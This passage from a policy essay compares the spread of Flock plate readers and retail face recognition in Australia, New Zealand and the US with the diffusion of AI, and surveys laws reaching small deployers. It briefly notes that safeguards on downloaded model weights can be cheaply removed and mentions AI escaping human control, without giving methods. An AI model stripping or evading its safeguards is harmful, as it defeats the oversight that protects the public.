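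Australia's Privacy Act generally exempts businesses with annual turnover of A$3 million or less. An exempt corner shop doesn't need to justify face recognition under the Act. It would struggle to do so under the Bunnings reasoning, because it has only one entrance and doesn't sell potential weapons such as axes. Some small businesses are still covered, including those that trade in personal information, as the legal-services firm Sprintlaw explains. A shop that swaps watchlists with its neighbors might therefore lose the exemption. It could also be sued under a separate law on serious invasions of privacy, which has applied since 2025.

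A draft bill that the government released on August 31, 2026, would require businesses to handle personal information in a way that is "fair and reasonable in the circumstances", but it would keep the A$3 million exemption and would not give people a direct right to sue over breaches of the Privacy Act. A 2023 government review had recommended changing both, according to *A new era for privacy* (Rountree, Guyot and colleagues, 2026).

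The regulator has limited capacity to check even larger businesses. It has funding for 175 staff in 2026–27, one fewer than the year before, while taking on several new duties (IDM's *Funding Squeeze hits OAIC as Privacy Reforms Land*). One of these concerns a rule that, from December 10, 2026, requires companies to say in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to help make decisions that could significantly affect people. The regulator says the rule may cover face recognition that keeps people out of shops.

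### New Zealand: a code for businesses of every size

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner issued rules specifically for biometrics, the Biometric Processing Privacy Code, on July 21, 2025. The code took effect on November 3, but businesses already using biometrics had until August 3, 2026, to comply (Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code*). It affects "businesses of all sizes", according to a government overview quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code for New Zealand comes into effect*.

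Those tests resemble Australia's, though the wording differs somewhat. Under the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025), a shop must show that face recognition is effective and that no method with less privacy risk could reasonably achieve the purpose "as effectively". That is close to the standard Kmart wanted in Australia. The shop must also have reasonable safeguards and take into account the cultural effects on Māori. If the benefit is mainly to the shop, such as losing less stock, it must outweigh the privacy risk "to a substantial degree". The test is easier to meet if the shop can show a public benefit, such as fewer assaults.

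Shops must tell customers far more than New York City requires. Before or when it scans customers, a shop must tell them about the scanning, its purpose and any alternative in a clear and conspicuous notice. It must also take reasonable steps to tell them how long it keeps the data and how to complain.

A business that cannot yet prove that face recognition works may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once by up to six more. During the trial, it can put off showing that the system is effective and necessary, but it must meet the other requirements. Woolworths began its Auckland trial after the code took effect. If it is relying on this rule, it has at most a year to gather good evidence that its system is effective and necessary.

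The Commissioner can investigate complaints and order a business to comply, and a tribunal can award damages. It is too early to know whether the code has changed what retailers do, since it has applied to older systems only since August.

Small shops may not know what the code requires. At the end of September 2026, nearly two months after the final deadline, the regulator was still writing its detailed guidance on face recognition for retailers and had no release date, according to the Privacy Commissioner's *How retailers can protect personal information* (2026). That month, some Auckland shopkeepers were displaying security-camera pictures of suspected shoplifters in their stores or posting them on social media. The regulator warned that these "walls of shame" could breach the Privacy Act (RNZ's *Retailers warned against displaying images of suspected shoplifters* (2026)). Unlike a watchlist,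 which only its operators can see, such a display is visible to any passer-by.

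## What does this pattern suggest about governing more capable AI?

Exempting small businesses from a rule makes sense if each can do only a little harm. The camera cases suggest that this reasoning fails once a vendor connects its customers, because a gate camera reveals little by itself but much more when police can search it together with thousands of others.

More capable AI could spread in the same way. The hypothesis to test is that falling costs and simple subscriptions make a capability available to buyers too small or too private for existing oversight to cover, and that a shared network then links the systems they bought separately.

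### How well the claim fits the cameras

The claim is right about oversight in most of the United States, where HOAs and shops can buy plate readers without a public vote. But some laws do apply to small buyers. New Zealand's biometrics code covers businesses of every size, and Illinois lets customers sue even a corner shop that scans their faces without a release.

Plate readers usually belong to a shared network, but face recognition works without one, as it did in the New Zealand supermarket trial.

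Flock's price per camera has risen since 2020, so falling costs explain less of the spread of these cameras than one might expect. Convenience may have mattered more, because a volunteer board can lease a camera without hiring an installer or running a server. Flock Safety's *Video Cameras* advertises "One Simple Subscription" that covers installation, maintenance, upgrades and support.

Researchers could test the claim on other products, such as tenant-screening software. They would need to find out how many of the landlords using it had to get anyone's approval, and whether one landlord's records affect another's decisions. The claim fails for that product if the vendor keeps each landlord's records separate. If the vendor pools them, a tenant whom one landlord rejects by mistake could have trouble renting anywhere in town.

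### How capabilities reach small buyers

AI that only a large company can afford to build often becomes cheap within a few years. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this process. A developer spends an amount *i* on computing power and gets a system with performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Because chips and algorithms both improve, the same spending buys more performance each year, which the paper calls the performance effect. Any given level of performance also costs less each year, which it calls the access effect.

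In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train software that could classify the photos in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. In 2021, it cost $5. The rates of improvement that Pilz and colleagues cite roughly account for this drop. The performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the necessary computation every nine months. Over four years, those rates give a 4-fold gain from chips and a 40-fold gain from algorithms, which together would bring $1,000 down to about $6.

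Large developers usually stay ahead because the same advances let them build something better. They lose that lead when a technology nears a performance ceiling, where further improvement hardly matters. The paper includes face recognition among its examples, with error rates as low as 1 in 1,000 on visa photos. Near such a ceiling, a small vendor can sell software almost as good as the leader's, though a shop with a badly placed camera may still get many false alerts.

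HOAs and shops don't train their own models. A small business can often rent access to a powerful model through an application programming interface (API), which connects its software to a model on the developer's computers. The developer can charge for each use and add safeguards. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without permission. Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing the weights is irreversible. Their analysis implies that small buyers will get most capabilities some time after large developers do, and that how a model is released will largely determine whether anyone can still supervise its use.

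### Preparing before a capability spreads

The most advanced models give some warning of what many people will be able to do later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to prepare, for example by helping critical infrastructure operators improve their cybersecurity.

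Toner bases her argument on the difference between tracking the most advanced systems and restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Governments can track the most advanced systems because few companies can afford to build them. A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so a government trying to restrict it must watch more and more people. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Eventually inspectors would have to scrutinize anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

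The buffer may be short. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. At that pace, small businesses would soon have capabilities that only the leading developers have now, and any rule that relies on those capabilities staying rare would stop working.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A restriction like this can give software makers time to fix flaws before attackers get a similar model.

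Lawmakers had an unusually long time to prepare for private use of plate readers. American police were using them by 2011, six years before Langley founded Flock. Arkansas and California had rules for private owners by 2016, but most states still have none.

This suggests that early warning does little unless legislators have a reason to act, and many people don't complain about a camera until it appears at the end of their street. If the buffer for a new AI capability lasted two years, the Texas legislature, which normally meets every other year, might have only one session to respond.

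Toner accepts that preparation may not be enough if AI advances very quickly. She also limits the argument to people misusing AI and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by when they take effect. Some measures limit which capabilities developers create or release. Adaptation measures reduce the harm from capabilities once they exist. They can make harmful use harder or more costly (avoidance), keep it from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterward (remedy).

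The paper's example is a criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails and get into a company's computers. Companies can make employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognize such emails, and keep some false documents on their servers so that stolen files are less useful.

The same framework also applies to a man who searches plate records to follow a former partner. Requiring a case number for each search, and prosecuting people who invent one, would count as avoidance. Deleting records after seven days would count as defence, because he would find little. Telling the former partner about the search and letting her sue would count as remedies. A state could adopt all of these measures without deciding who may own a camera.

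Bernardi and colleagues expect more and more small organizations and individuals to be able to develop and use advanced AI, and they think that government oversight of each one would be "both difficult and undesirable". HOAs are a small-scale example of this problem, since a state could hardly inspect every subdivision's cameras. But it could set rules for the few companies that supply most of them.

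### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have more time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". They argue that people and organizations are slow to change how they work, which limits how fast even a powerful technology can spread. They advise governments to improve resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected harm, and to help useful AI spread.

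The camera cases only partly support the view that small businesses should adopt AI gradually and learn from their mistakes. Flock took about nine years to reach more than 120,000 cameras, which is slow compared with recent progress in AI. But an HOA that joined had to change very little, because the vendor ran the system and the police did most of the searching. When a subscription requires no new skills, small buyers may adopt a technology faster than legislators can respond.

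In a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor write that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as disasters. Diffuse risks would include thousands of small invasions of privacy. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that their arguments against drastic regulation do not apply to laws about harms that AI already causes.

### Which rules would reach a small business?

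Legislators can put duties on the developer of an AI system, the deployer, or anyone who causes a particular harm. The table shows which rules would apply in each place to a shop with ten employees that uses AI to sort job applications and answer customers' questions online.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers of the most powerful models | No |
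| EU duties for high-risk AI | Developers and deployers | Yes, from December 2, 2027 |
| EU disclosure rules for chatbots | Businesses that use or supply them | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Developers and deployers | Possibly, from January 1, 2027 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Usually not |
| Federal purchasing rules | Federal agencies, and suppliers through their contracts | No |
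| Main federal law on job discrimination | Employers with 15 or more employees | No, though many state laws would |

The frontier-AI laws deliberately exclude small businesses. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Those companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits starting in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

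Brookings estimated that California's law covers five to eight companies. By 2023, OpenAI had already used more than 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, and the law's computing threshold is less than ten times what that training used. Brookings therefore cannot be right that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

Flock might meet the revenue test, but nothing suggests that it has trained a model of that size. The harms its cameras have contributed to would not count as catastrophic either, because the laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That scope is sensible for a law about disasters, but it leaves everyday misuse to other laws.

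The EU's AI Act also puts duties on deployers. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and check that it meets the act's requirements before selling it. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system and keep its logs. Software that sorts job applications is high-risk, so the shop would have the deployer's duties. A plate reader at a gate probably isn't high-risk, because it identifies cars rather than people's faces or bodies.

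The EU has postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a deployer who repurposes an AI system for a high-risk use takes on the developer's duties. A small shop that used an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore have to do the same paperwork as a software company, and it is unlikely to know this.

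Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026. The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Alston & Bird reports that the law has no exemption for small-business deployers, but LawFuel describes a conditional exemption for organizations with 40 or fewer employees.

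The Colorado law also stops developers and deployers from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). This could help a small buyer that has to accept a vendor's standard terms, as most HOAs presumably do.

California's rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's but have "vastly different thresholds" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, mainly those with tens of millions of dollars in revenue or data on very large numbers of people. HOAs are generally nonprofits, which that law does not cover.

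Governments can also influence AI through what they buy. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep people in charge of it. A companion memo set contract terms, including limits on using agencies' data to train commercial models. Under the 2024 rules that these memos replaced, tracking people's cars with plate readers was presumed to affect their rights.

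Purchasing rules could help private customers indirectly if a vendor built one product to government standards and sold it to everyone. The camera cases give little reason to expect this. Flock's seven-day retention default does not apply to private customers, even though they use much of the same equipment. A vendor can easily turn on stricter settings only for the customers who demand them.

Laws against stalking, fraud and discrimination apply to the harm itself, whatever tool a person uses. They don't need to define AI, and most of them cover small businesses. But someone has to discover the harm first, and the shop's rejected applicants may never learn that software ranked them. The police stalking cases suggest that such laws work better when victims or other outsiders can see a log. Washington State's warrant rule takes another approach by limiting police access.

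Congress could change this division of duties. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its final wording, the bill could strengthen controls on developers while removing Colorado's duties for deployers.

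### New capabilities through a software update

A system can also change after a board or council has approved it. For example, Flock Safety (2025) presented FreeForm, its plain-language search, as a way for police to look for vehicles across all of the company's plate readers and video cameras. According to Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, the tool now searches video as well as vehicle records and sends alerts when something relevant appears. Flock Safety also markets it to hospital security teams, who can search with a witness's own words.

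In August 2025, Flock announced another plain-language tool for police, which can find a few dozen relevant images in seconds. Privacy advocates called it "abominable", according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025).

These tools make old cameras more useful for surveillance. Finding a particular person in a month of video used to require watching it, and few people had the time. Flock Safety describes FreeForm as a way to search "existing" systems, so customers don't need to install more cameras.

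Flock says that FreeForm, its plain-language search tool, does not use facial recognition and that it has a policy to prevent invasive searches. The ACLU of South Dakota assumes that the tool could search for anything the cameras capture. It also notes that Flock planned to let police get live video and 15-second clips from plate readers, which had previously supplied still photos.

For a customer, this resembles the performance effect, since a similar yearly payment buys a more capable system. The upgrade is not always automatic. Berkeley's police proposed a separate contract for investigative software, which the city council could vote on. An HOA whose subscription includes upgrades may never hold such a vote.

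Boards and councils could deal with this by approving particular uses instead of devices. If a board approved cameras only to record plates, it would have to vote again before anyone used them to search for people. Such a rule would be harder to write for general AI because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, a new model's capabilities can appear abruptly and are hard to predict.

### What a cloud vendor can control

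A vendor that runs its customers' systems on its own servers can log their activity, restrict a feature or cut off a customer. When Flock changed its rules in August 2026, the changes applied to a platform used by thousands of police agencies in 49 states, according to Fortune. A state inspector would need years to visit that many customers. An AI developer that sells access through an API has similar power over the businesses that rent its models.

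But the vendor decides how to use that power. Flock had earlier given outside agencies access to data from the Mountain View, California, police department without telling the department. The ACLU (2026) found that many of the August changes fell short, and said the threat to privacy comes from the broad collection and sharing of location data. A law that relies on vendors would therefore have to specify what they must log and who can see the logs.

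Nobody has this kind of control over a model that people can download. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when powerful models run on local hardware, outsiders cannot detect misuse or enforce safeguards. Small teams with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards cheaply, according to Bernardi and colleagues. A developer may lose control without choosing to, as Meta did when its Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving researchers access on request.

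Plate readers have a milder version of this problem. Anyone can run plate-reading software on an ordinary security camera, but an owner who doesn't join a network loses the automatic police alerts and the link to other cameras. Those are much of what the subscription provides, whereas a downloaded language model can work just as well without a network.

Vendors of general AI may therefore have less control over their customers than Flock has. Most small businesses will probably still rent AI, because running a powerful model takes money and skill. Duties on cloud vendors should work fairly well against careless shops but much less well against criminals willing to download a model.

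### Other limits of the comparison

Cameras stay in one place where people can see them, so volunteers can map plate readers from the street, and residents of Shadow Lake noticed theirs. But people walking past a shop can't tell whether it uses AI to rank job applicants. If the public didn't notice plate readers for years, it could take even longer to notice less visible systems, which makes registration and disclosure more important for general AI than for cameras.

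A plate reader does one main job, so a legislature can define it and list its permitted uses. But a shop might use the same general-purpose model to write advertisements and screen job applicants. The model's developer cannot foresee every use, and the shop may not realize that screening applicants is far riskier than writing advertisements.

The possible harms differ even more. A wrongly accused shopper can get an apology and perhaps damages, but no lawsuit would make up for a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help. The camera cases are therefore a better guide to everyday misuse by ordinary businesses than to catastrophic risks, where waiting to learn from mistakes could allow far too much harm.

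### The case against broad control

If small buyers are hard to supervise, a government might try to keep powerful AI away from them. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such measures impose enormous burdens. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Those limits were partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas anyone can copy a file of model weights.

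Broad control would also concentrate power. If only a few companies could offer advanced models, they would decide who could use them and on what terms. Bernardi and colleagues list more widely shared decision-making power, more competition and more outside scrutiny among the benefits of publishing models' weights. The camera cases support this concern, because thousands of police departments and private owners already depend on Flock's choices about retention, logging and sharing.

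Rules for deployers are most burdensome for organizations with no compliance staff. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost businesses. The state says it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replies that the state is not bound by this statement. The Chamber represents businesses that want lighter rules, but its objection is reasonable because a ten-person shop cannot plan around a prosecutor's discretion.

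The EU has tried to ease the same burden. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendments that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties also simplify some obligations for smaller organizations. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time.

Restrictions can also block good uses. Bernardi and colleagues observe that removing knowledge of viruses from a model might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. A ban on private plate readers would have deprived police of the HOA camera data they used in the Sugar Land case.

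These objections are much weaker against requiring a large vendor to keep logs and turn sharing off by default, which costs a small customer almost nothing, than against licensing every user or banning small buyers. For the most dangerous capabilities, governments can also control the materials needed to cause harm. Pilz and colleagues give the example of screening synthetic DNA orders, which could stop someone from making a pathogen even if the necessary knowledge were widely available. The supplier would check the order whether the buyer had used a rented model, a downloaded one or none at all.
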